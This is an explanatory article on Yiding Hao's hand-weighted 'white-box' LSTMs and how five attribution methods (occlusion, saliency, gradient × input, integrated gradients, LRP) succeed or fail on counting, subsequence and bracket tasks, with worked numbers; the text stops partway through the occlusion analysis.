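# Hao's white-box LSTMs: testing attribution methods on networks built by hand

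## Why test attribution methods on networks built by hand?

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input for how much it contributed to the output. For text, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, with colour laid over the words or symbols, and assume the network relied on the strongly coloured ones. The many existing methods often disagree. Ding and Koehn's *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) shows three methods colouring the phrase "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" differently, for the same language model and the same predicted next word. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), Yiding Hao, then at Yale University, proposed a way to test the methods. He applied them to small networks whose weights he had set by hand, so he knew beforehand how each network reached its answer. The networks are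 LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory.

One of Hao's tasks is to decide whether a string over the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc* as a subsequence, meaning that the two letters appear in that order, possibly with others in between. The string *aacb* qualifies because either *a* forms *ab* with the final *b*. The *c* plays no part, because it comes before the *b* and there is no *d*. Hao built two networks for this task, one that counts letters and one that simulates a finite-state automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads), and both correctly answer True for *aacb*. A correct heatmap would colour both *a*s and the *b* and leave the *c* blank. In Hao's sample heatmaps, methods colour the *c* or miss at least one *a* on one network or the other. Across all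 his tests, none of the five methods gave the expected heatmaps on every network.

If Hao had trained the networks on examples, a coloured *c* would have been ambiguous. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers, but it doesn't determine how the network reaches them. The network might have learned some quirk involving *c*, which the heatmap would be showing accurately, or the attribution method might be wrong. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) give the same two explanations for any heatmap that looks odd. Human judgement is of limited help in deciding which is true. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) describe an example in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. In a corpus of newsgroup posts they used, the surname Kolstad occurs 13 times, 11 of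 them in posts about electronics. An attribution method marked the name as evidence for that topic, and a human annotator did not. Poerner and colleagues thought the network had probably learned to associate the name with electronics, which would make the annotator wrong, but they couldn't be sure without knowing how the network worked.

### Earlier tests

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that every experiment they could think of ran into this difficulty. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have and that one can check by proof. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an input differs from a reference input (the baseline) in a single feature, and the network's outputs on the two differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks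 that compute the same function, even if they are wired differently. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies both axioms, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method, violates implementation invariance.

Methods that satisfy axioms of this sort can still disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for each, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. Another method, from the economics of cost sharing, also satisfies the axioms but splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

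Ablation tests check an attribution method against the network's own behaviour. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring features first, and the sooner the prediction changes, the better the method is judged to be. But an input with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. The test also favours methods that resemble it. When Arras and colleagues removed up to three words at a time from film-review sentences, they set random removal at 0 and occlusion, which scores a word by blanking it out, at 100, because occlusion works so much like the test. On that scale, LRP reached 97 and gradient × input 66. These scores measure agreement with deletion, which is itself a disputed standard.

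In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network rather than the input. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the weights were replaced, so those heatmaps could hardly have depended on what the network had learned. The check is a good way to catch bad methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method is correct, since a heatmap may change with the weights and still be wrong every time. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also made the failures less certain by showing that the results depend on the distribution of the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on images designed for the purpose. Researchers still use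 the check, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

A more direct approach is to build a dataset in which the important features are known. Poerner and colleagues joined fragments of different documents and counted a hit when a method's top-scoring word came from a fragment on the topic the network had predicted. They also had networks predict whether a singular or plural verb follows a sentence beginning such as "the link provided by the editor above", and checked whether the subject, "link", got the top score.

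Arras and colleagues used a cleaner task, training 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to subtract one number in a sequence from another. Only about 25% of occlusion's total score fell on the two positions that mattered, compared with 98% for gradient × input and 99% for LRP. They thought this was probably because the networks had never been trained on a sequence with one of its two numbers missing. Datasets like these determine which features should matter for the task, but we still have to assume that the trained network uses those features and no others. That assumption is fairly safe for a one-unit LSTM that subtracts almost perfectly.

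Hao had earlier relied on the opposite kind of assumption. His paper *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, from April 2020, about six months before the white-box paper, used LRP to study a trained LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. He wanted to know whether the model chooses between "is" and "are" by finding the verb's subject or by using accidental regularities in its training text. In most types of sentence, when the model chose correctly, the subject had a higher score than the other noun. The model also tended to be more accurate on sentence types where the subject more often had the top score (a correlation of 0.65). Hao concluded that the model matches verbs with their subjects.

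Poerner and colleagues had graded attribution methods by assuming that the network was sensible. Hao instead assumed that the method was sensible and used it to grade the network. His interpretation of one result depends on this assumption. The word "the" often scored about as high as the noun after it, or higher, although it carries no information about number. Hao described it as rescaling the noun's score. That may be how the model works, or it may be an artefact of LRP, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

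Hao addressed this in the white-box paper, published in the proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop that November. He kept the idea of a task with known relevant features but replaced the trained network with one whose weights he chose himself, which he called a white-box network. If those weights make the answer depend on the *a*s and the *b*, then a coloured *c* should be the attribution method's error. He built four such networks for three tasks.

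### How an LSTM computes its answer

Each symbol enters the network as a vector with one entry per letter of the alphabet, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest, so that *a* is (1, 0, 0, 0) and *b* is (0, 1, 0, 0). After step $t$ the LSTM holds two vectors: the cell state $c^{(t)}$, which is its running memory, and the hidden state $h^{(t)}$, which the next step and the output layer read. To update them it computes four more vectors from the current symbol $x^{(t)}$ and the previous hidden state. One is a candidate $g^{(t)}$ for addition to the memory, with entries between −1 and 1. The others are the forget gate $f^{(t)}$, the input gate $i^{(t)}$ and the output gate $o^{(t)}$, with entries between 0 and 1. Then

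$$c^{(t)} = f^{(t)} \odot c^{(t-1)} + i^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)}$$

$$h^{(t)} = o^{(t)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate how much of the candidate joins it. The function tanh squashes the new memory into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in the hidden state. After the last symbol, a linear layer turns the hidden state into one number for each possible answer, the answer's logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

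The gates get their range from the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the candidate gets its range from tanh. Both curves are steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. At $z = 0$ the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25. At $z = 5$ its value is 0.993 and its slope is below 0.007. At $z = 50$, the setting in Hao's counting networks, it falls short of 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and the slope is just as small. A unit on the flat part of its curve is saturated, so small changes in its input have almost no effect. Saturation is useful when setting weights by hand, because a saturated gate behaves like a switch that is either open or shut. But it causes problems for any attribution method based on slopes, because the derivative with respect to a symbol can be practically zero even when that symbol opened or shut the gate.

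### The five methods

Let $\hat{y}_c(X)$ be the logit of answer $c$ on the input $X$, a matrix whose row $t$ is the vector for the $t$-th symbol. Occlusion scores a whole symbol at once. The other four methods first give a score $R_{t,i}$ to each entry $X_{t,i}$, and Hao adds these up to get one score per symbol, $R_t = \sum_i R_{t,i}$. Summing is a convention, and the choice can matter. In preliminary trials on language models, Ding and Koehn got much worse results when they used the length of each word's gradient vector.

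Occlusion replaces the symbol's vector with zeros and records the change in the logit:

$$R_t = \hat{y}_c(X) - \hat{y}_c(X \text{ with row } t \text{ set to } 0)$$

The row of zeros stands for no letter. The LSTM still takes a step at that position, so occluding a symbol differs from deleting it.

Saliency is the derivative of the logit with respect to each entry:

$$R_{t,i} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial X_{t,i}}$$

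At a position that holds an *a*, the sum over entries includes the derivatives for *b*, *c* and *d*, so the score mixes in how the logit would respond to letters that are not there. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the entry's value:

$$R_{t,i} = X_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial X_{t,i}}$$

Since the absent letters have the value 0, only the derivative for the letter present survives.

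Integrated gradients (IG) was designed for saturated units. It averages the derivative along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled. With Hao's baseline, a matrix of zeros, the formula is

$$R_{t,i} = X_{t,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}_c(\alpha X)}{\partial (\alpha X_{t,i})}\, d\alpha$$

and the scores add up to the difference between the logit on the input and the logit on the baseline.

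A one-variable function from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why the path matters. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so saliency and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½ and IG gives 2 × ½ = 1. Occlusion also gives 1.

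LRP works backwards from the output. Hao introduced it in his April study with the case of a woman who has two part-time jobs and pays tax on her combined income. Suppose the jobs pay 300 and 100 and she takes home 320. The tax applies to the total, so no part of the 320 belongs to either job outright, but it is natural to divide it in the same proportion as the gross pay, 240 to 80. LRP makes this kind of division at every layer. It starts with the logit as the relevance of the output. For a unit that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$, the share passed down to unit $i$ is

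$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

and each lower unit adds up the shares it receives. The stabiliser $\epsilon$, which Hao sets to 0.001, keeps the division from exploding when $z_j$ is close to zero. For a $z_j$ of 0.5 it trims the shares by about 0.2%; for a $z_j$ of 0.001 it cuts them in half. Apart from what the biases and the stabiliser absorb, the relevance that reaches the inputs adds up to the logit.

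In an LSTM the cell state is a sum of old memory and new material, so LRP can split its relevance between the two by the same rule. A gate multiplies a signal, and there is no obvious way to divide a product's relevance between its factors, so gates need a separate rule. Hao follows Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), who treat the gate as a fixed multiplier in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, passing all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by scaling how much of the signal got through.

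The evidence for this choice was good when Hao adopted it. On LSTMs trained to add two numbers, Arras and colleagues (2019) found a correlation above 0.999 between the LRP score at the first number's position and the number itself. When they divided the relevance between gate and signal in proportion to their values, the correlation fell below 0.01. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) added a theoretical justification for using the rule in standard LSTMs. But the rule gives a symbol no relevance for opening or closing a gate, even when that is the only way the symbol affects the answer.

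## How are the four networks built, and what should a correct heatmap show?

The three tasks come from formal language theory, which studies sets of strings defined by exact rules and the kinds of machine that can recognise them. They test an LSTM's ability to count, connect distant symbols, and follow nested structure. Hao set the weights of each network so that it imitates a simple machine that solves its task.

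### More *a*s than *b*s

In the counting task, the network reads a string of *a*s and *b*s and answers True if there are more *a*s than *b*s. A machine with one counter can do this by adding one for every *a* and subtracting one for every *b*. Each letter changes the counter by the same amount, so Hao expects the attribution scores to be about the same size, with opposite signs for *a*s and *b*s. A correct heatmap of *aaabb* would show the three *a*s in one colour and the two *b*s in another, all about equally strong.

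An LSTM can hold a counter in a single unit of its cell state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) described how in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. The forget and input gates stay at 1, so the new memory is the old memory plus the candidate, and the current symbol determines the candidate's sign. Hao's counting network does this with one unit. All its gates stay at $\sigma(50)$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The candidate is $v = \tanh(u)$ for an *a* and $-v$ for a *b*, with $u = 0.5$, so $v$ is about 0.462.

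On *aaabb* the memory goes from 0 to 0.462, 0.924 and 1.386, then back to 0.924 and 0.462. The logit for True is the hidden state, $\tanh(0.462)$, or about 0.43. The logit for False is a constant of about 0.22, so the network answers True. With one more *b*, the memory and the True logit would both be 0, and the network would answer False. The paper gives the constant as $\tanh(v)/2$ (0.216) in its main text and $v/2$ (0.231) in its appendix. Both values lie between the True logit for a tie and the True logit for one surplus *a*, so the network's decisions are the same.

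LSTMs are well suited to counting. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) analysed LSTMs as their weights grow very large and every gate and candidate saturates. Each memory unit can then only keep or erase its old value and add −1, 0 or 1, so the number of values it can reach grows in proportion to the length of the string. In a simple recurrent network, which squashes its whole state at every step, that number stays fixed. Hao cites this analysis for the claim that saturated LSTMs accept only "counter languages", which a machine with counters can recognise. Merrill later revised the claim, because it depends on how "counter language" is defined. In *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020), he also noted that a saturated LSTM can compare a counter with any threshold, whereas a classical counter machine can only check whether it is zero. The constant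 False score in the counting network is such a threshold.

Trained LSTMs can also learn to count with their memory units, but less exactly than the hand-built counting network. Weiss and colleagues trained one to recognise strings of $n$ *a*s followed by $n$ *b*s, with $n$ up to 100, and found individual memory units counting up and down. The network worked up to $n = 256$ and then drifted, because its gates weren't fully saturated and its steps up and down differed slightly. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, later used the same counting mechanism to build an LSTM by hand for this language. It was correct for every $n$ they tested, up to 1,500, while their best trained network first failed at $n = 73$.

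### The SP task with counters

The SP task asks whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc* as a subsequence. The two letters must appear in that order but can be any distance apart, so the task tests long-distance connections. It is named after the strictly piecewise languages, which are defined by the subsequences their strings do or don't contain.

Hao expects a symbol to get a nonzero score if and only if it belongs to one of the four pairs. In a correct heatmap of *acb*, the *a* and the *b* are coloured and the *c* is not. *aacc* contains no pair, so none of its symbols should be coloured. Hao compares this criterion to the pointing game, a test for image classifiers in which the highest-scoring pixel has to lie on the object that the classifier named. Here, a subsequence takes the place of the object.

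His first network for the task has seven counters. Four count the *a*s, *b*s, *c*s and *d*s read so far. The other three count only letters that complete a pair: counter 5 the *b*s that come after an *a*, counter 6 the *c*s that come after a *b* or a *d*, and counter 7 the *d*s that come after a *c*. After *aaabbc* the memory is

$$c^{(6)} = v\,(3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The 2 in fifth place stands for the two *b*s, which both follow an *a*, and the 1 after it stands for the *c*, which follows a *b*.

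Every *b* offers $v$ to both counter 2 and counter 5, and an input gate decides whether counter 5 accepts it. The gate's value is

$$i_5^{(t)} = \sigma\left(2m\,h_1^{(t-1)} - m\right)$$

where $m = 50$ and $h_1$ is the hidden value of the *a* counter. Before any *a* has appeared, $h_1$ is 0 and the gate is shut at $\sigma(-50)$. It opens once $h_1$ rises above one half. The gate for counter 6 depends in the same way on the *b* and *d* counters, and the gate for counter 7 on the *c* counter. All other gates stay open.

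We can follow this on *acb*, with $u = 0.7$, the value Hao uses for this network, which makes $v$ about 0.604.

1. The *a* raises counter 1 to 0.604. Its hidden value is $\tanh(0.604)$, or 0.540.
2. The *c* raises counter 3 to 0.604. It also offers 0.604 to counter 6, but the network has read no *b* or *d*, so that gate is shut.
3. The *b* raises counter 2 and offers 0.604 to counter 5. The gate there is at $\sigma(100 \times 0.540 - 50) = \sigma(4.015)$, or 0.982, so 0.594 gets through. The hidden value of counter 5 becomes $\tanh(0.594)$, about 0.533.

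The True score is the sum of the last three hidden values, here 0.533. The False score is again a constant, 0.270 by the formula in the main text or 0.302 by the one in the appendix, so the answer is True either way.

The *c* contributes nothing to this score, which matches the expected heatmap. The *a* contributes only by opening a gate, since nothing it adds to the memory reaches counter 5. LRP's rule for gates gives no relevance to a symbol that contributes only in this way.

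In step 3, the stored *a* has to exceed 0.5, and at 0.540 it only just does. With $u = 0.6$ it would be 0.491, the gate would open to only 0.28, and the True score would be 0.151. That is below the False score, so the network would answer *acb* wrongly. Hao reports True scores of 0.533 at $u = 0.7$ and 0.151 at $u = 0.6$ for *accb*, where the extra *c* changes nothing. A second *a* would remove the problem by raising the hidden value well above 0.5.

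### The SP task with an automaton

The second network for the SP task gives the same answers using a finite-state automaton. The automaton only has to track which letters would complete a pair if they came next, not how many *a*s it has read. Those letters depend on whether the string so far contains an *a*, whether it contains a *b* or a *d*, and whether it contains a *c*, which gives eight combinations. One further state, which the automaton never leaves, records that a pair has already appeared. The smallest automaton for the task therefore has nine states.

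Hao's construction uses one hidden unit for every combination of a state and a most recent letter, which would be 36 units for nine states and four letters. At each step, exactly one unit is active. When the network reads a *b*, the candidate is 0.762 at every unit labelled *b* and 0 everywhere else. The input gates are open only at units that represent a correct move from the current state. The one unit with both a nonzero candidate and an open input gate gets a hidden value of $\tanh(0.762)$, or 0.642. The forget gate, set at $\sigma(-50)$, erases the previous step's memory.

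On *acb* the automaton moves from the start to "an *a* has occurred", then to "an *a* and a *c* have occurred", then to "pair found". This makes the unit for "pair found" with *b* as the last letter active. The output layer adds up the units for accepting states for the True score and the units for the other states for the False score, so True gets 0.642 and False gets 0.

The string *cdb* ends with the same hidden state, although its pair is *cd* and a correct heatmap would leave its *b* blank. By the end of the string, this network has no record of which letters formed the pair. The counter network does have one, since *acb* raises counter 5 and *cdb* raises counter 7. Hao still expects the same heatmaps from both networks, because he derives the correct heatmaps from the task.

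The idea of pairing states with letters comes from Korsky and Berwick's *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), which used it to prove that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite automata do. In their version, a unit receives 1 if its letter is the current one and 1 if the previous unit leads to it. A bias then subtracts 1, so only the unit that receives both signals stays positive. Hao's LSTM selects the unit with a candidate and a gate instead.

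Korsky and Berwick switch on one unit labelled with the start state before the network reads anything, while Hao represents the start state by a hidden state of all zeros and uses the biases of the input gates to pick the correct first move. As a result, any step that leaves Hao's hidden state at zero sends the automaton back to the start. Occlusion does this when it replaces a symbol with a row of zeros, because the zero input produces no candidate and the forget gate erases whatever was stored.

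### The next closing bracket

In the third task, the network reads the beginning of a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket can come next. After `[([]` the answer is `)`, because the round bracket is the last one still open. After `[()]` the answer is None, because nothing is open. The last unclosed bracket determines the prediction, so Hao expects it to have the score of largest magnitude. He doesn't say what scores the other brackets should have.

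The task comes from Sennhauser and Berwick's *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018). They chose balanced brackets of two types because a classic theorem makes them a test case for all context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting. Their largest trained LSTM, with 50 units, made errors on only 0.38% of test strings. But in a smaller one with 10 units, the error rate was more than five times as high at distances and nesting depths left out of training, and they concluded that LSTMs don't learn the underlying rules. Hao builds the rules into the networks by hand, so the networks don't have to learn them.

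The natural machine for the job has a stack, a list that can grow or shrink only at one end, called the top. An opening bracket goes onto the top, and a closing bracket removes the one it matches. A network with finitely many units of finite precision can't hold an unlimited stack, so Hao fixes a maximum size $k$ and uses $2k + 1$ memory units. With $k = 4$, the stack `([(` is

$$(1,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

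A round bracket is 1 and a square bracket is −1. The fourth entry is the top of the stack, here a round bracket. The first three entries hold the brackets beneath it, `([`, and an empty place. The next four entries give the height of the stack, three, as three 1s and a 0. The last entry is positive if the stack is empty.

Keeping the top in a fixed place makes the output simple. The score for `)` is the hidden value of the top unit, the score for `]` is the negative of that value, and the score for None is the hidden value of the last unit. Updating the top is harder. When an opening bracket arrives, the old top has to move down to the first free place. The network finds that place by subtracting the next height entry from each one, which turns (1, 1, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0) and opens the input gate at the third place only.

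When a closing bracket arrives, the highest bracket remaining below has to become the new top. The candidate for the top unit is $\tanh(ms)$, where, for a stack of size 4,

$$s = 16\alpha + (h_1 + 2h_2 + 4h_3)$$

Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the previous hidden values of the three places below the top, and $\alpha$ is 1 for `(`, −1 for `[` and 0 for a closing bracket. The weights are powers of two, and they keep doubling for a larger stack. An opening bracket has a large enough weight to always determine the sign. With a closing bracket, only the sum in parentheses remains, where each place has twice the weight of the one below it. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, the highest occupied place outweighs all the lower ones combined.

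Suppose the network reads `)` with the stack at `([(`. The hidden values of the first two places are 0.762 and −0.762, so the sum is $1 \times 0.762 - 2 \times 0.762 = -0.762$. With $m = 50$, the candidate is $\tanh(-38)$, which is −1 for all practical purposes, and a square bracket becomes the new top. The large multiplier removes all trace of the size of the sum and keeps only its sign. (The appendix doubles the powers of two in the sum, which doesn't affect the sign.)

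Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, built a stack of similar size in an LSTM. For two types of bracket, theirs needs two units per level of depth, or eight units where Hao's needs nine. The top of their stack can move, and the output gate exposes only the top to the next step. Their training results were also more encouraging. With nesting limited to three or five levels, their trained LSTMs had error rates below 0.01% when tested on strings longer than any in the training set.

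Hao reports that all four networks solve their tasks perfectly, but the weights printed for the bracket network fall slightly short in one case. When a closing bracket arrives, the input to the empty-stack unit is 2 minus the hidden values of the height units. If two brackets were open, this should come to 0, since one is still open afterwards. But tanh keeps each hidden value below 1, so the result is slightly positive, and the multiplier raises it to nearly 1. After `[()`, None therefore scores practically the same as the correct answer, `]`. No string in Hao's sample heatmaps ends this way, so the flaw doesn't affect the predictions they are meant to explain.

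## Which methods fail on which networks, and why?

Hao tested five methods on four networks. Of the twenty combinations, he judged that only two fully matched his expectations, gradient × input and IG, both on the counting network.

| Method | Counting | SP, counters | SP, automaton | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Right signs, unequal sizes | Misses repeated letters | Marks irrelevant letters | Inconsistent |
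| Saliency | All zero | Favours late letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| Gradient × input | As expected | Misses repeated letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| IG | As expected | Marks the pair, often unevenly | Erratic | All zero |
| LRP | Blanks balanced prefixes | Misses the first letter of a pair | Last letter only | Finds the matching bracket |

Hao's heatmaps show scores only as colours, but his published weights are enough to calculate the numbers for short strings, and these scores help explain the failures.

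### Counting

On *aaabb* the logit for True is 0.43. Raising the *a* entry increases this logit at a rate of 0.32, and raising the *b* entry lowers it at the same rate. These rates are the same at every position because the memory is a plain sum. Gradient × input keeps only the derivative for the letter present, so it gives 0.32 to every *a* and −0.32 to every *b*. IG gives 0.43 to every *a* and −0.43 to every *b*, and the scores for the three *a*s and two *b*s add up to the logit. Both heatmaps are what Hao expected.

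Saliency uses the same derivatives but adds the two at each position, which gives 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The derivatives also cancel on every other string of *a*s and *b*s, so saliency gives every symbol a score of zero on this network.

Another way of combining the derivatives would avoid this. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists three common ways: taking the mean, the sum of absolute values, or the length of the gradient vector. The derivatives would cancel in the mean as they do in the sum, but not in the other two. Arras and colleagues squared the derivatives before adding them, which would give every letter of *aaabb* a score of about 0.20. This would still not produce the expected heatmap, because squares are never negative, so the *a*s and *b*s would have the same colour.

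Occlusion gets the signs of the scores right but not their sizes. Blanking an *a* in *aaabb* lowers the memory from 0.46 to 0 and the logit from 0.43 to 0, so the *a* scores +0.43. Blanking a *b* raises the memory by the same amount, to 0.92, but tanh is flatter there and the logit only reaches 0.73, so the *b* scores −0.30. Someone reading this heatmap might conclude that the network gives less weight to *b*s, although a *b* moves the counter exactly as far as an *a*.

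LRP gives nearly the same scores as IG on *aaabb*, but it goes wrong on *aabbb*. There the counter goes up two steps, comes back to zero after the fourth letter, and ends one step below zero. At each step LRP divides the memory's relevance between the old memory and the new letter. As Hao set out in his earlier study of a trained language model, the old memory's share is

$$\frac{f^{(t)}\, c^{(t-1)}}{c^{(t)}}$$

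At the last step of *aabbb*, the old memory $c^{(4)}$ is zero, so LRP assigns it no relevance. The final *b* gets the whole logit of −0.43, and the first four letters get nothing. Their total of zero is correct, since *aabb* leaves the counter where it started, but they should have two positive and two negative scores that cancel. LRP can't recover those scores from a total of zero. On *aaabbb*, the final memory and the logit are both zero, so LRP has no relevance to pass back and the heatmap is blank. Gradient × input and IG still give the *a*s and *b*s nonzero scores on this string.

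Hao suspected that the blanks appear because the memory returns to exactly zero, so he tested this by making the gates leak. The constant $m$ sets how close an open gate's value is to 1. He built versions of the network with $m$ from 4 to 12 and ran LRP on 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s.

| $m$ | Average memory at a count of zero | Accuracy | Strings with blank prefixes |
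|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | −0.0035 | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 7 | −0.00049 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 9 | −0.000067 | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The blanks almost disappear at $m = 4$, but by then the network gets a tenth of the strings wrong.

The LRP formula also shows why the scores fade before the memory is exactly zero. Suppose a balanced prefix leaves a small remainder $\delta$ in memory. The share of relevance that reaches this memory is proportional to $\delta$, so it is tiny. At the next step back, LRP divides by the memory's value to split this share among the letters that produced it. Dividing by $\delta$ would restore the scores to full size, but the stabiliser adds 0.001 to the size of the divisor. The scores for the prefix are therefore multiplied by

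$$\frac{|\delta|}{|\delta| + 0.001}$$

With the average remainders in the table, that is about 0.90 at $m = 4$, 0.33 at $m = 7$ and 0.003 at $m = 12$. Removing the stabiliser wouldn't help on the original network, because $\delta$ is exactly zero there and the division would be undefined.

Researchers knew about this kind of problem before 2020. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on a method called DeepLIFT, mentions LRP's numerical instability. Like LRP, DeepLIFT works backwards through the network, but it tracks how far each unit is from its value on a reference input. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje noticed that a naive rule would pass no importance back through a unit whose positive and negative contributions cancel, so they added a special case to make sure some is passed back. Hao didn't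 test DeepLIFT but recommended it for future work.

### The SP task with counters

On the counter network, occlusion and gradient × input both do well for the input *acb*. Blanking the *a* shuts the gate that lets the *b* through, and blanking the *b* leaves the pair incomplete. Either change lowers the True score from 0.53 to 0, so occlusion gives the *a* and the *b* 0.53 each, and it gives the *c* 0. Gradient × input gives the *a* 0.24, the *b* 0.31 and the *c* 0.

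Both heatmaps fail when the input contains a second *a*. In *aacb*, either *a* is enough to open the gate, so blanking one of them changes the True score by only 0.008, while blanking the *b* changes it by 0.54. The derivative for each *a* is also practically zero, because the gate is saturated. Only the *b* has any visible colour. Shrikumar and colleagues had described the same failure in a network with two inputs, each sufficient to produce the full output. When both inputs are on, switching off either one has no effect, and the derivative for each is zero.

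IG does better because it raises all the letters together from zero, so it passes through the point where the gate opens. On *aacb* the gate opens about 40% of the way along the path. The True score jumps there, and IG attributes the jump to the two *a*s. Each *a* gets about 0.13 and the *b* gets 0.27.

With only one *a*, as in *acb*, the gate doesn't open until nearly 90% of the way along the integration path. By then the *b* has almost reached its full value, so most of the True score appears when the gate opens, and the *a* gets roughly nine tenths of the total. IG colours both letters of the pair and leaves the *c* blank, which is all the criterion for this task requires. But the network depends equally on both letters, and the *b* is so faint that Hao needed a footnote to say it was coloured.

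LRP has the opposite bias. The *a*s act only through a gate, and LRP assigns no relevance to gates, so the *b* gets the whole score and the *a*s get zero, however many there are.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* defends this rule by arguing that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to carry it themselves. In Hao's network, the gate does carry information about whether an *a* has occurred. The rule worked almost perfectly for Arras and colleagues on addition and subtraction, where the numbers themselves have to reach the output.

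In *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on assigning credit for delayed rewards in reinforcement learning, Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed an LSTM to suit LRP. They fixed its forget gate at 1 and let the external input enter only through the candidate. They still warned that a network might use its gates while LRP gave them no relevance. Hao's counter network has both design features, and it uses gates that LRP gives no relevance.

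Saliency does worst. On *acb* it gives 0.24 to the *a*, 0.87 to the *c* and 1.00 to the *b*, so the irrelevant *c* scores more than three times as much as the *a*. This happens because saliency includes the derivatives for letters absent from each position. At the *c*'s position, a little *a* would open the gate further, which adds 0.37 to the score, and a little *b* would form a pair with the first *a*, which adds 0.49. At the last position, a little *d* would complete *cd* with the *c*, which adds 0.69. A letter near the end of a string has more earlier letters to pair with, which helps explain why saliency tends to favour late positions whatever letters they hold.

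The methods disagree even about a string as simple as *aacb*, and when they agree, it may be for different reasons. Occlusion assigns the *a*s almost no relevance because there are two of them, while LRP assigns them none because they act through a gate. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to the methods' mathematical choices, such as IG's path and LRP's rule for passing relevance back.

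### The SP task with an automaton

The automaton network gives the same answers as the counter network but produces very different heatmaps. Saliency, gradient × input and LRP colour only the last letter, whatever it is, because the forget gate erases the memory at every step and leaves only the last letter's candidate at the end. Earlier letters affect the answer by determining which input gates open. Saliency and gradient × input miss this effect because the gates are so saturated that their derivatives are practically zero. LRP misses it because it gives gates no relevance, saturated or not. On *cdb*, all three methods would colour only the irrelevant *b* and miss the pair *cd*.

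Hao found no obvious pattern in the IG heatmaps, but the weights suggest a cause. The network's current state affects how it processes the next letter only if the active unit's hidden value is above one half. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along IG's path, this value is $\tanh(\tanh \alpha)$, which passes one half at about $\alpha = 0.62$. Until then, the network processes every letter as if it were the first in the string. Once the automaton starts to work, the True score on *acb* jumps from 0 to about 0.5, and most of the credit goes to the *a* and the *c*, because their units have to become strong enough to open the next gates. The *c* has no bearing on whether the string contains a pair, but the automaton has to pass through its unit to reach the right state.

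Occlusion also looks erratic at first, though here Hao did find the explanation. Blanking a letter sends the automaton back to its start state, and it begins again with the next letter. On *acb* this has the following effects:

1. Blanking the *a* changes nothing at that step, since the automaton was already at the start. It then reads *cb*, which contains no pair. The True score falls from 0.64 to 0.
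2. Blanking the *c* sends the automaton back to the start, so it forgets the *a*. It then reads only *b*, and the True score again falls to 0.
3. Blanking the *b* leaves the hidden state at zero when the string ends, so the True score is 0.

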